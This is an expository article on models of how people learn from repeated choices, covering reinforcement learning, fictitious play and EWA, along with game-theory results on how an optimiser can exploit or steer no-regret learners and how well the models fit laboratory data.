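# How predictably people learn from repeated choices, and how far algorithms can steer them

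## Learning from repeated choices, and what it means to steer it

People learn from repeated choices when they face the same kind of decision many times, see how each choice turns out, and choose differently as a result. A shopper who goes back to the stall that sold good fruit is learning this way, as is a goalkeeper who has noticed that one striker mostly shoots left. Psychologists study this learning with tasks built like slot machines, and economists use games that people play for small sums in a laboratory. Researchers in both fields have developed short formulas that use a person's past choices and results to calculate the probability of each possible next choice.

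An algorithm can also use such a formula to estimate what a person will do next, and it may control part of what the person sees, such as the opponent's move or which button gives a reward. An *adaptive learner* changes their choices in response to past results by a roughly stable rule. *Steering* means choosing what a learner experiences so that their later choices move toward a target. Both ideas are easiest to see in games small enough to work out by hand.

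### Games that punish a pattern

A repeated game is one that the same players play round after round, seeing each result before the next round starts. In matching pennies, two players each turn a coin to heads or tails in secret and then show it. One of them (the learner, in the examples below) wins if the coins match, and the opponent wins if they differ. If a win scores 1 and a loss 0, the payoffs are these, with the learner's first:

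| | Opponent shows heads | Opponent shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| Learner shows heads | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Learner shows tails | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

No single choice is safe for either player. *A taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 × 2 games* (Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues, 2017) describes how the players' best responses form a cycle. If both choose heads, the other player does better to switch to tails. The matcher then does better to switch to tails too, which gives the other player a reason to return to heads, and the cycle continues.

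If the learner shows heads with probability p, an opponent who always shows tails wins with probability p, and one who always shows heads wins with probability 1 − p. At p = 0.6, for example, the opponent can win 60% of rounds by always showing tails. Both replies win exactly half the time only when p = ½, and then no mixture of them can do better.

Rock-paper-scissors works the same way with three moves. Rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper, paper beats rock, and equal moves draw. The row player's payoffs are:

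| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 |

In rock-paper-scissors, a player who has to reveal a move first always loses to a competent reply. A robot hand at the University of Tokyo wins every round against people by reading their moves with a very fast camera. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (Roughgarden, 2018) explains that the disadvantage disappears if the player has to reveal only the probability of each move. Someone who plays each move a third of the time will win, draw and lose equally often, whatever the other player does.

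If a player doesn't choose rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, an opponent can win on average. Let r, p and s be the probabilities that the player chooses rock, paper and scissors. Against that player, rock earns s − p on average, paper earns r − s, and scissors earns p − r. These three averages add up to zero, so at least one is positive unless all are zero, which happens only when r, p and s are equal. Someone who plays rock 60% of the time and splits the rest evenly loses an average of 0.4 points a round to an opponent who always plays paper.

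In each game, the players are at the *mixed equilibrium* when both randomise evenly, meaning that neither can gain by changing strategy alone. Von Neumann's minimax theorem, which Roughgarden derives from linear programming, shows that in every two-player game of pure competition, each player has a randomised strategy that secures the value of the game even if the opponent knows the probabilities in advance. That value is 0 in rock-paper-scissors and ½ in matching pennies on the scoring above.

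Using each move equally often is not enough, though. Someone who plays rock, paper, scissors in a repeating order uses each move a third of the time and loses every round to an opponent who has spotted the order. To be protected, a player must be equally likely to make any move next, given everything that has happened so far. A habit of switching after a loss breaks this condition, as does favouring rock. Randomising evenly also prevents a player from taking advantage of a predictable opponent. In matching pennies, an evenly randomising player wins half the rounds on average against anybody, including an opponent who shows heads every time. To do better, a player has to respond to what the opponent does, and responding by a stable rule creates another pattern.

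### Slot machines and reinforcement learning

In a bandit task, there is no opponent, and the player chooses repeatedly among options whose rewards can be learned only by trying them. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019) uses a teaching example in which a participant makes 1,000 choices between two machines. One pays 1 with probability 0.2 and the other with probability 0.8; otherwise they pay nothing. A player who knew these probabilities would collect about 800, and one who chose at random would collect about 500.

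Win-stay-lose-shift is about the simplest rule that responds to results. The player repeats a choice that won and switches away from one that lost. Wilson and Collins describe a noisy version in which the player follows the rule most of the time and picks at random with some small probability ε. In matching pennies, the rule makes the matcher copy the opponent's last move, because staying after a win and shifting after a loss both lead to the coin the opponent just showed. An opponent who alternates heads and tails would therefore beat the noisy version in a fraction 1 − ε/2 of rounds, or 90% if ε is 0.2.

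Reinforcement learning, in the sense psychologists use, is more gradual. It raises the chance of actions that paid when the player took them. The player carries a value Q for each option and, after choosing one and receiving reward r, updates that option's value:

new Q = Q + α(r − Q)

The difference r − Q is the prediction error, or how far the reward departed from what the player expected. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of that error goes into the new value. A second formula, the softmax rule, turns values into choices:

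probability of option k = exp(βQₖ) / (sum of exp(βQᵢ) over all options i)

When β is 0, the player ignores the values and chooses at random. As β grows, the player picks the highest-valued option more reliably. With α = 0.5, β = 3 and starting values of zero, one win on the second machine raises its value to 0.5, and the player then chooses it with probability 0.82. If the machine fails to pay on that next try, its value falls to 0.25 and the probability to 0.68.

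Wilson and Collins also describe a rule they call a choice kernel. It tracks how often a person has recently picked each option and raises the chance of picking it again, whether or not it brought a reward. The rule models habit, which a predictor can use just as well as learning from reward.

### Fictitious play

A reinforcement learner in matching pennies treats heads and tails as two slot machines and never considers that somebody is choosing on the other side. Fictitious play, which goes back to work by Brown in 1951, starts from the opponent. The player counts the opponent's past moves, treats the frequencies as a forecast, and chooses the action with the highest expected payoff against them:

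believed probability of move a = (times the opponent has played a) / (rounds so far)

action = the one with the highest average payoff, given those beliefs

If an opponent has played rock in 60% of rounds so far and split the rest evenly between paper and scissors, the best response to that record is paper. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which uses a similar example, explains that the method is called "fictitious" because each player acts as if the others followed a fixed strategy, when they are adapting too.

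*The Confluence of Networks, Games and Learning* (2021) writes the counting as a running average. After round k, the new belief is the old one times (1 − 1/k), plus 1/k on the move the opponent just made. This has the same form as the value update above, except that the learning rate shrinks. The second observation moves the belief halfway toward the observed move, and the hundredth moves it one percent of the way. A fictitious player with a long history is therefore slow to change its belief. A player can also start with prior beliefs, and *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (2026) gives each player a number for how much confidence those beliefs carry.

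Robinson proved in 1951 that when two fictitious players meet in a zero-sum game, their *average* strategies approach a solution of the game. *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) restates the theorem in terms of exploitability, which falls to zero for both averages. Fictitious players can still be exploited on individual rounds. In matching pennies, the averages approach even randomisation, but on any given round the player makes one definite best response to a set of counts, so anyone who has kept the same counts can predict the move unless there is a tie.

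### Experience-weighted attraction

Reinforcement learning uses only the payoff the player received. Fictitious play makes no distinction between what the player earned and what the player would have earned by doing something else. Camerer and Ho (1999), in *Experience-weighted Attraction Learning in Normal Form Games*, built a model with a dial between the two. In experience-weighted attraction (EWA), each action has an *attraction* A, which plays the part of the value Q, and the player also has an experience weight N that says how much the past counts against the latest round. Both change after every round t:

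N(t) = φ(1 − κ)N(t−1) + 1

A(t) = (φN(t−1)A(t−1) + weight × payoff) / N(t)

The payoff is what the action earned, or would have earned, against the move the opponent made. The weight is 1 for the action the player took and δ for every other action. The player then chooses according to the softmax rule, with λ in place of β as the sensitivity parameter.

Camerer, Ho and Chong, in *Behavioural Game Theory*, interpret each parameter psychologically. The weight δ reflects how strongly a person attends to forgone payoffs, meaning those they would have received from actions they didn't choose. The parameter φ is the share of an action's old attraction that carries over to the next round. It may be lower because the player forgets, or because they believe the situation is changing and deliberately discard old information. The parameter κ determines whether payoffs accumulate or are averaged. When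 κ = 1, N stays at 1 and attractions accumulate, so a player can lock in on one action. When κ = 0, attractions are weighted averages.

Particular settings give back the simpler rules:

| Settings | Resulting rule |
|---|---|
| δ = 0, κ = 0 | Reinforcement learning, averaging payoffs |
| δ = 0, κ = 1 | Reinforcement learning, accumulating payoffs |
| δ = 1, κ = 0, φ = 1 | Fictitious play |
| δ = 1, κ = 0, φ between 0 and 1 | Fictitious play that gives recent rounds more weight |
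| δ = 1, κ = 0, φ = 0 | Response to the opponent's last move only |

In the fictitious-play row, φ = 1 and κ = 0, so N goes up by one each round, and δ = 1, so every action receives its full payoff whether or not the player took it. Each attraction is then the average of what that action would have earned against all the opponent's moves so far (with some starting weight on the initial attraction). This average equals the action's expected payoff against the observed frequencies, which is what a fictitious player computes. But softmax with a finite λ makes the better action more likely, not certain, so EWA gives stochastic fictitious play and reaches the strict version only as λ grows without limit.

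The reinforcement row also needs a small correction. With δ = 0 and κ = 0, the chosen action's attraction follows the value update above with a learning rate of 1/N(t), which starts at 0.53 and settles at 0.1 when φ = 0.9 and N(0) = 1. But the attractions of *unchosen* actions shrink toward zero in EWA, so an option ignored for fifty rounds loses nearly all its value. In the standard value update, unchosen actions keep their values, as in the model that *Neurocomputational training to boost reward learning and sensitivity in anhedonic individuals* fits to bandit choices.

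Camerer and Ho estimate δ at roughly 0.5 and φ between 0.8 and 1, so real players seem to fall between the two simple theories.

### One round of matching pennies

In this example, a learner wins 1 when the coins match and 0 otherwise. The parameters are φ = 0.9, κ = 0, λ = 3 and N(0) = 1, and both attractions start at zero. In round one the learner shows heads, the opponent shows tails, and the learner loses.

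The experience weight becomes 0.9 × 1 + 1 = 1.9. Heads earned nothing, so its attraction stays at zero. Tails would have earned 1. If δ = 1, its attraction rises to 1/1.9, about 0.53, and the softmax rule gives

probability of tails = exp(3 × 0.53) / (exp(3 × 0.53) + exp(0)) ≈ 0.83

An opponent who knows the rule shows heads in round two and wins 83% of the time. The opponent can compute the attractions without having watched the learner play, because with δ = 1 those attractions depend only on the opponent's own moves.

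If δ = 0, the learner ignores the win that tails would have brought. Both attractions are still zero, so the learner plays heads and tails with probability 0.5 each, and knowing the formula doesn't help the opponent in this round. If δ = 0.5, the learner plays tails with probability 0.69.

An opponent can predict a pure reinforcement learner's next choice better than chance after the learner's first win, but not after its first loss. Had the opponent shown heads in round one, the learner would have won, and the attraction of heads would have risen to 0.53 even with δ = 0. The learner would then repeat heads with probability 0.83. This result depends on how payoffs are scored. Camerer and colleagues subtract the lowest possible payoff from every payoff so that none is negative, which makes a loss count as 0. If a loss counted as −1 instead, the learner with δ = 0 would play tails 83% of the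 time after losing with heads, and the learner with δ = 1 would do so 96% of the time.

Sensitivity to payoffs (λ) matters at least as much as δ, and being a poor learner gives some protection against steering. At λ = 1, the learner with δ = 1 shows tails with probability 0.63, while at λ = 0 the probability stays at 0.5. Pangallo and colleagues find this pattern more generally in a simplified EWA model. Players who forget quickly and respond weakly to payoffs settle into near-random choice, while players who adapt fast in games like matching pennies cycle or behave chaotically.

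### Predicting, exploiting and steering

The 83% in the example is a prediction. Using it to win by showing heads is exploitation, which means using predictions of a learner's choices to gain at that learner's expense. Neither is steering. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2002), in *Sophisticated EWA Learning and Strategic Teaching in Repeated Games*, distinguish players in much the same way. Their adaptive player follows EWA. A sophisticated but short-sighted player forecasts what others will do and chooses the best response. A far-sighted player looks several rounds ahead and "teaches", choosing moves for their effect on what the learner will do later.

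How accurately a model predicts choices doesn't determine how much players can gain from its advice. Camerer and colleagues measure a theory's "economic value", which is how much more players would have earned by acting on its forecasts than they earned by their own choices. In one coordination game, where payoffs depend on the group's median choice, a self-adjusting form of EWA correctly predicted the next choice 74% of the time. Advice based on such forecasts would have raised earnings by only 1.5%, because players were already doing about as well as they could. In another game, players choose a number from 0 to 100, and the one closest to a set fraction of the average wins. The model predicted the exact choice only 8% of the time, but its advice would have raised earnings by about 50%, presumably because a forecast that is slightly off can still be good enough to win.

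It therefore makes sense to measure the two separately, as *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) does for 43 programs that people had written for rock-paper-scissors competitions. It measures how well a trained predictor can predict each program's moves and how much an opponent can win from the program.

Turning a forecast into profit can also be hard. Pangallo and colleagues note that a player who recognises a cycle in the other's moves could systematically outguess them, but that finding the pattern takes effort, and that two forecasters who try it on each other can make play irregular again. Profiting is probably harder in larger games. In *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*, Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2018) generated payoff tables at random and counted how often the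 players' best replies form a loop, as they do in matching pennies. With ten moves per player and strongly opposed payoffs, only 2.7% of games had no such loops. When learning fails to settle in games this large, play is often so complicated that statistical forecasting helps little.

To steer a learner, the opponent has to know how the learner's *next* choice depends on what the learner is about to see. The learner with δ = 1 is now 83% likely to show tails. If the opponent exploits this by showing heads, the learner's attractions to heads and tails become almost equal. The learner then shows heads with probability 0.53 in round three, and the opponent loses most of the advantage. To keep the learner showing tails, the opponent has to show tails again in round two, even though this loses the round 83% of the time. The learner then shows tails with probability 0.89 in round three.

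Steering is a poor way to win at matching pennies. Over rounds two and three, the exploiting opponent expects 1.36 wins and the steering opponent expects 1.06, even if the steering opponent switches to exploiting at the end. Steering makes sense only for an opponent who wants tails for some other reason, or in a game where the later gain is bigger than the early loss.

Lending is such a game. Camerer and colleagues analyse an experiment in which a borrower meets a series of eight lenders, each of whom sees what happened before. If a lender refuses to lend, both earn 10. If the borrower repays a loan, the lender earns 40 and the borrower earns 60. If the borrower defaults, the lender loses 100 and the borrower earns 150. A borrower who defaults at once and never gets another loan ends with 220, while one who repays seven times and defaults on the eighth loan ends with 570. By repaying, the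 borrower gives up 90 in each early round but teaches later lenders to lend.

Most lenders who learn this are better off. In that second case, the first seven earn 40 each instead of 10, and the eighth loses 100. Actual play went roughly this way, except that lenders grew wary toward the end. Borrowers rarely defaulted early and usually did so in the last two rounds, when few lenders were still lending. Camerer and colleagues contrast this trust-building with an established firm that fights each new competitor at a loss until others learn to stay away, which benefits the firm and harms everyone else. The far-sighted player uses the same method in both cases, so knowing that someone is steering a learner does not tell us whether the learner gains or loses.

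## What theory says an opponent can gain from a predictable learner

Computer scientists have worked out how much one player can gain, over many rounds, from knowing exactly how the other player learns. They call the two players the *optimiser* and the *learner*. The learner follows a fixed rule that turns past payoffs into choices. The optimiser knows this rule and the payoffs, and can plan every move in advance. The optimiser's gain depends on the game and on how well the learner's rule limits *regret*.

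### Regret and swap regret

A learner's regret is how much more it would have earned by always playing the single action that was best in hindsight. Suppose a learner wins 40 of 100 rounds of matching pennies against an opponent who showed tails 55 times. Always showing tails would have won 55, so the regret is 15. A rule is *no-regret* if, whatever the other player does, its expected regret is o(T), meaning it grows more slowly than the number of rounds T. Regret per round therefore shrinks toward zero.

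*Swap regret* is harder to keep small. For each action, we calculate how much more the learner would have earned by switching to the best single alternative in every round where it played that action. Swap regret is the sum of these gains over all actions. A learner can have no regret overall and still have swap regret if it played one action at consistently bad moments.

Fictitious play is not a no-regret rule. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) reviews a version called follow-the-leader, which always picks the action with the highest total payoff so far. An opponent who makes the leading action fail every round leaves the learner with nothing, even though some fixed action would have won about half the rounds. The same attack works on any rule that doesn't randomise.

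Whether a learning rule is *mean-based* matters more for steering. Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017), in *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer*, call a rule mean-based if it rarely plays an action whose average past payoff is clearly worse than another's. More exactly, if an action's total payoff so far is more than γT below another's, the rule plays the worse action with probability at most γ, where γ shrinks to zero as T grows. Many standard no-regret algorithms are mean-based.

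### From a model of people to a no-regret algorithm

EWA, the model that psychologists and economists fit to human play, becomes such an algorithm when δ = κ = φ = 1 and N(0) = 1. Each action's attraction is then a running total of what the action earned or would have earned. Softmax chooses each action with probability proportional to its weight, exp(λ × total), so each point added to the total multiplies the weight by exp(λ). This is the multiplicative-weights algorithm, also known as exponential weights or Hedge.

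Whether the rule is no-regret depends on the sensitivity λ. Hartline shows that with k actions, T rounds and payoffs between 0 and 1, regret per round is at most 2√(ln k / T) if each point of payoff multiplies an action's weight by 1 + √(ln k / T). For two actions and 1,000 rounds, λ is then about 0.026 and total regret is at most 53. In general, λ has to fall as T grows to keep the learner from overreacting, but more slowly than 1/T, or the learner will hardly learn.

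In matching pennies, an opponent can exploit a learner that reacts too strongly to past results (λ = 3) by alternating heads and tails. In odd rounds the learner's totals for the two sides are equal, so it wins half the time. In even rounds it picks the side the opponent has just shown 95% of the time, so it wins only 5% of the time. Overall, the opponent wins 73% of rounds. Against a learner with λ = 0.026, the same alternation gives the opponent only about three extra wins in 1,000 rounds.

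Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *Noise Shapes the Surplus*, study this kind of gain in games of pure competition. If λ falls in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the current round, an optimiser's gain above the value of the game can grow with the square root of the number of rounds, so quadrupling the rounds only doubles the gain. Random errors in the learner's record of payoffs don't generally remove the gain. But no optimiser can gain a fixed amount per round from a no-regret learner in matching pennies or rock-paper-scissors, because everything the optimiser wins above the value of the game adds to the learner's regret.

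### What committing first is worth

In games that are not purely competitive, the natural benchmark is the *Stackelberg value*, V. This is the most the optimiser can earn per round by announcing a strategy first, possibly a randomised one, to an opponent who then plays a best response. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, prove that if no action of the learner's is weakly dominated (never better than some mix of the others), then for any ε > 0 the optimiser can guarantee at least (V − ε)T − o(T) against any no-regret learner. The optimiser plays the Stackelberg strategy every round, adjusted slightly so that the desired reply is strictly best. Every other reply then lowers the learner's payoff by at least a fixed amount, so a no-regret learner can choose one in only o(T) rounds.

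Deng and colleagues also prove that the optimiser can earn no more than VT + o(T) if any one of three conditions holds:

- the two players' payoffs always add up to the same constant
- the learner has no swap regret, meaning that expected swap regret is o(T)
- the learner has only two actions

When payoffs are constant-sum, the learner does almost as well as the best fixed reply to the optimiser's overall mix of moves, so the optimiser gets at most V per round. The same limit holds against a learner with no swap regret. If we group the rounds by the learner's action, that action is nearly a best response to the optimiser's mix of moves within each group. The optimiser therefore earns at most V per round, as if it had announced its mix for each group in advance. The limit also holds against a no-regret learner with only two actions, because the only possible swaps replace one action with the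 other, and ordinary regret already limits what the learner could gain from either swap.

The protection can fail with three actions. Deng and colleagues prove that, for some game and some V′ greater than V, the optimiser can earn at least V′T − o(T) against any mean-based learner.

### How the optimiser uses the learner's averages

The game they use has these payoffs, with the optimiser's first:

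| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

(The proof replaces the 0.1 with a number that shrinks as T grows.) The optimiser would like to play Bottom while the learner plays Right, but a learner who expects Bottom prefers Mid. If the optimiser announces Bottom with a probability above one half, the learner plays Mid and the optimiser loses 2. If that probability is one half or less, the optimiser earns at most 0 whatever the learner does. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

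Suppose the game lasts 1,000 rounds and the learner always plays the action with the highest total so far. A mean-based learner does nearly the same, with some delay at each change. The optimiser plays Top for 500 rounds, then Bottom for 500.

| Rounds | Optimiser | Learner | Learner's totals for Left, Mid, Right at the end | Optimiser earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Top | Left | 50, −500, 0 | 0 |
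| 501–550 | Bottom | Left | 0, −450, 0 | 0 |
| 551–1,000 | Bottom | Right | −450, 0, 0 | 900 |

In the first phase, the optimiser gives Mid a very poor record but earns nothing itself. When the optimiser switches, Mid immediately becomes the best reply, but its total takes 500 rounds to recover, so Right looks better to the learner until the very end. Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2022) say learners can be misled this way because their memory keeps their responses far from the current best one.

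The learner has no regret here, because its payoffs total 0 and always playing Mid or always playing Right would also have earned 0. But its swap regret is 450, because Mid would have earned 1 in each of the 450 rounds when it played Right. As Hartline explains, a learner who limits swap regret keeps a separate record for the rounds spent on each action. When that learner switches to Right, its record for those rounds shows that Mid would have earned more, so it moves to Mid almost immediately and the optimiser's plan fails.

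Durmann and Kleber (2026) confirm in *Mean-based algorithms* that any mean-based learner has only o(T) regret in this example, and they prefer to call such learners predictable rather than exploitable. This seems fair for this game, since the learner would also have earned 0 against the Stackelberg strategy. The optimiser clearly steers the learner, but its gain of 900 points doesn't reduce the learner's payoff.

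Finding the best plan in other games is hard. Deng and colleagues treat the learner's totals as a position that the optimiser moves around, and the learner plays a different action in each region. They leave open how to compute the best route. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) gives hardness results for this problem.

### Selling to a learner

In an auction, the same method can leave the learner worse off. Braverman and colleagues consider a seller who offers one item per round to a single buyer, whose value for it is drawn at random each round. The buyer learns separately for each value. In their example, the item is worth 1/4 to the buyer half the time, 1/2 a quarter of the time and 1 a quarter of the time. With the best fixed price, the seller earns an average of 1/4 per round, or 300 over 1,200 rounds.

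Suppose instead that the buyer can bid 0 and get nothing, or bid 1 and get the item. The seller charges winning bids nothing for 600 rounds and then charges 1. With a value of 1/2, the buyer gains 1/2 per purchase in the free phase and loses 1/2 per purchase afterwards. The total gain from bidding 1 stays positive until the end, so the buyer keeps overpaying. With a value of 1/4, the buyer loses money three times as fast as they gained it and gives up at round 800. The seller collects 200 between rounds 601 and 800, when the buyer always buys, and another 200 in the last 400 rounds, when the buyer buys half the time, for a total of 400.

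With more bidding options, the seller can take nearly all of the buyer's value. Braverman and colleagues prove that for any constant ε > 0, a seller facing a mean-based buyer has a strategy that earns at least (1 − ε) × (average value) × T − o(T), which is close to 600 in the example.

They also construct a no-regret rule that protects the buyer by limiting regret relative to each fixed bid and to what the buyer would have done with any lower value. A buyer with value 1/2 would then notice that the buyer with value 1/4 was right to stop at round 800. A seller facing this rule earns at most what the best fixed price would earn plus a term of order m√(δT), where m is the number of possible values and δ is the regret of the algorithm the rule is built on.

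A seller can earn an intermediate amount from a buyer who uses a mean-based rule but never bids above the item's value. In the example, the seller can still make 350 by lowering the minimum bid over time. Braverman and colleagues give a linear program that computes the most a seller can earn from such a buyer, up to an o(T) term.

### Helping someone who is still learning

A helper faces a similar modelling problem. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a robot that assists a person in a bandit task. The person suggests an option, and the robot pulls that option or a different one. Only the person sees the reward, so the robot has to infer which options give the best rewards from the person's suggestions.

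Chan and colleagues trained neural networks to play the robot with simulated people, over 50 rounds with four options. Some robots had the correct model of how the person learned. Another assumed that the person already knew the best option and occasionally slipped. The table shows how much each changed the total reward, compared with no help:

| Simulated learner | Correct model | Assumes the person already knows |
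|---|---|---|
| Best average so far, with 10% random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling (picks options by their chance of being best) | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Upper credible limit (favours uncertain options) | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Gittins index (close to optimal alone) | −0.71 | −1.50 |

The wrong model was worse than no help in four of the five cases. A robot that treats early choices as settled preferences can keep a learner on an option that was only lucky at first, so the learner never finds out about the others. Modelling the wrong kind of learning also did harm. The robot trained for Thompson sampling left the first learner in the table worse off by 2.18, but the robot trained for that first learner helped all four learners that had room to improve.

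Learners that followed win-stay-lose-shift gained the most from the robot's help, although the rule does poorly alone. The robot can tell from the learner's next suggestion exactly whether the last pull was rewarded, so it can work out the rewards and play almost optimally. An opponent in matching pennies can easily beat the rule for the same reason. Chan and colleagues didn't test any of this on real people.

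### How far the theorems apply to people

The theorems are about very long games. Against a multiplicative-weights learner with λ = 0.1, the optimiser earns about 730 points in the 1,000-round Top-and-Bottom game, but only about 7 if the game lasts 100 rounds, with 50 of each move. In the shorter game, the learner doesn't settle on Left quickly enough, and the optimiser loses almost as much in the first phase as it gains in the second.

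People also discount old payoffs, according to most of Camerer and Ho's estimates of φ, whereas a mean-based rule never does. If attractions accumulate with φ = 0.9, the buyer with value 1/2 stops bidding after seven purchases at full price, however long the free phase lasts, instead of overpaying for the whole second half. A long free phase is therefore wasted on such a buyer, though a seller could still try short spells of free and expensive items.

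The optimiser in these proofs knows what kind of rule the learner follows, and often the exact rule. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026) relaxes this assumption by giving the optimiser only advice about the learner's algorithm. An algorithm facing a person has to estimate the rule from the person's choices. The assistive bandit shows how much a wrong estimate can hurt performance, at least when the algorithm is trying to help the person.

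Finally, the learner never suspects that anyone is planning around the rule. Braverman and colleagues accept that a more thoughtful buyer would do better, but point out that a buyer can't easily tell whether a run of high prices is a lasting change or an anomaly. Search engines rarely publish how they set minimum prices, so even a suspicious advertiser may have little information to work with. Estimates of real advertisers' regret suggest that many behave roughly like no-regret learners. But a person who becomes suspicious can change the rule, and the optimiser's guarantees then no longer hold.

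## How well learning models describe people in laboratory games

Learning models predict people's next choices better than chance in a wide range of laboratory games. They do much worse in games like matching pennies, where a correct prediction is worth most to an opponent. Researchers don't agree on which learning rule people follow, and people differ a great deal. Different rules make similar predictions in many games, so a model can fit well even if people learn in some other way.

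### Testing a model on new data

Researchers estimate a model's parameters, such as its learning rate, from people's choices. A model with many parameters can match those choices closely by fitting random variation in the data, so researchers usually test it by keeping the estimates fixed and predicting a separate set of choices. This test can reverse how models rank. For example, Camerer and Ho found that reinforcement models often matched the first part of their data better than belief-based models such as fictitious play, but predicted the rest worse.

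Erev and Roth (1998), in *Predicting How People Play Games*, tested reinforcement learning on a new experiment and on every existing one they could find in which people played at least 100 rounds of a game whose only equilibrium is mixed. In their model, each action has a score that grows when the action earns a payoff, and the player chooses actions in proportion to their scores. If heads has a score of 30 and tails has 10, the player chooses heads 75% of the time. They simulated each experiment using parameters from the others. Even a version with one parameter came closer to people's play than the equilibrium did, and letting old scores fade improved the predictions.

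Equilibrium is a fairly weak benchmark because it makes the same prediction in every round. The learning models are also fitted to group averages. Shachat and Swarthout (2008), in *Learning about Learning in Games through Experimental Control of Strategic Interdependence*, follow Erev and Roth in searching for the parameters that best match how often players choose each action in blocks of 20 rounds. A model can match those proportions and still be poor at predicting what one person will do next.

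### Seven games compared

Camerer, Ho and Chong report a harder test, on individual choices in seven games. They estimated each model on data from 70% of the participants and used it to predict the 4,674 choices made by the other 30%. The table shows hit rates, meaning the percentage of rounds in which a player chose the action with the highest predicted probability.

| Game | Guessing | EWA | Self-tuning EWA | Reinforcement | Fictitious play | No learning |
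|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the group's median choice | 14 | 79 | 74 | 74 | 82 | 49 |
| Coordination with a good and a bad outcome | 7 | 47 | 47 | 45 | 25 | 5 |
| Patent race | 18 | 65 | 65 | 65 | 53 | 40 |
| Choosing between two markets | 50 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 66 | 51 |
| Price matching | 0.8 | 43 | 46 | 41 | 36 | 27 |
| Guess a fraction of the average | 1 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| Games with only a mixed equilibrium | 21 | 36 | 36 | 33 | 34 | 35 |
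| All seven, mostly shared parameters | about 20 | 49 | 51 | 46 | 40 | 36 |

This version of the fictitious-play model gives recent rounds more weight. The "no learning" model is quantal response equilibrium, in which players make noisy best responses to each other's average behaviour and never change how they play.

Every learning model beats guessing in every game, often by a wide margin. But in the games with only a mixed equilibrium, the best learning models reach 36% accuracy, compared with 35% for the model without learning. In these games, self-tuning EWA typically gave the action that a player went on to choose a probability of about 0.24, compared with 0.23 for the model without learning. Most of what these models can predict in such games therefore seems to come from players favouring some actions over others, and very little from how they respond to recent results.

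Learning models also do badly in repeated games where both players can gain by cooperating, such as the prisoner's dilemma. Shachat and Swarthout cite two earlier studies that found this.

Self-tuning EWA does best when all the games share one set of parameters. Ho, Camerer and Chong, in *The Economics of Learning Models*, designed it to answer the complaint that EWA has too many parameters to estimate. It leaves only the sensitivity λ free and calculates the others from what the player has seen. The most important formula sets φ, the share of old learning that the player keeps:

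surprise = sum, over the opponent's possible moves, of (how often the opponent has made that move so far − how often they made it just now)²

φ = 1 − surprise / 2

Suppose an opponent makes the same move nine times and a different one in round ten. The frequencies of the two moves are 0.9 and 0.1 over all ten rounds, and 0 and 1 in the latest round. The surprise is 0.81 + 0.81 = 1.62, so φ is 0.19, and the player drops about four-fifths of what they had learned. If the opponent had repeated the first move, φ would be 1. In games with only a mixed equilibrium, where opponents should vary their moves, the formula uses the last few rounds together so that ordinary variation doesn't count as a big surprise.

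Such formulas could fit seven games partly by luck, so Camerer and colleagues announced at conferences in 2001 that they would analyse any data that others sent by the end of the year. Three groups sent data. In the one set analysed so far, from a game of guessing a fraction of the average, self-tuning EWA predicted better than reinforcement learning but worse than fictitious play.

### What the weight on missed payoffs means

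Camerer and Ho's estimate of about 0.5 for δ comes from three sets of experiments. Taken literally, it means that a payoff players missed affects their later choices about half as strongly as one they earned. Camerer and colleagues suggest that two mental processes may be involved. A fast, automatic one reinforces whatever the player did, and in a slower one the player considers whether another choice would have been better. On this view, δ measures the strength of the slower process.

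The estimate varies a lot between games, however. In Camerer and colleagues' plot of results from 20 data sets, the points are scattered across the range of possible values. Many of those from games with mixed equilibria lie close to pure reinforcement learning, with a low δ.

An estimate of 0.5 could also come from a group in which nobody has a δ of 0.5. If half the players respond fully to missed payoffs and half ignore them, fitting a single δ to everyone is likely to give a value somewhere in between. An algorithm that shows people what a rejected option would have paid would then strongly affect half of them and have no effect on the rest.

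### Differences between people

Cheung and Friedman (1997), in *Individual Learning in Normal Form Games*, estimated a belief-learning model separately for each player. Some players had long memories, as in fictitious play. Others responded only to the latest round (Cournot learning), and some fell in between. A single model of the average player fitted significantly less well and sometimes led to wrong conclusions.

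Differences in how long players' memories are matter a great deal for prediction. If an opponent in matching pennies shows heads 20 times and then tails once, a player trying to match the opponent's coin will show heads next if they have a long memory, but tails if they have a short one. A model that gives every player the same average memory can't predict both choices.

Chmura, Goerg and Selten (2012), in *Learning in experimental 2 × 2 games*, show that the best model of a group can differ from the best model of its members. They used data from 864 people who each played one of twelve games for 200 rounds, with new random pairings each round. In simulations, two new models came closest to matching how often the group chose each action, but self-tuning EWA best predicted what each individual would do next.

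One of the new models, action-sampling learning, is a version of fictitious play in which the player recalls a few of the opponent's past moves at random and chooses the best reply to that sample. In the other, impulse-matching learning, the player receives an impulse after each round toward whichever action would have paid more, and chooses each action in proportion to its share of past impulses. Suppose a player in matching pennies is trying to match an opponent who shows heads in 70% of rounds. Then 70% of the player's impulses are toward heads, so the player shows heads 70% of the time. This wins 58% of rounds (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), while always showing heads would win 70%.

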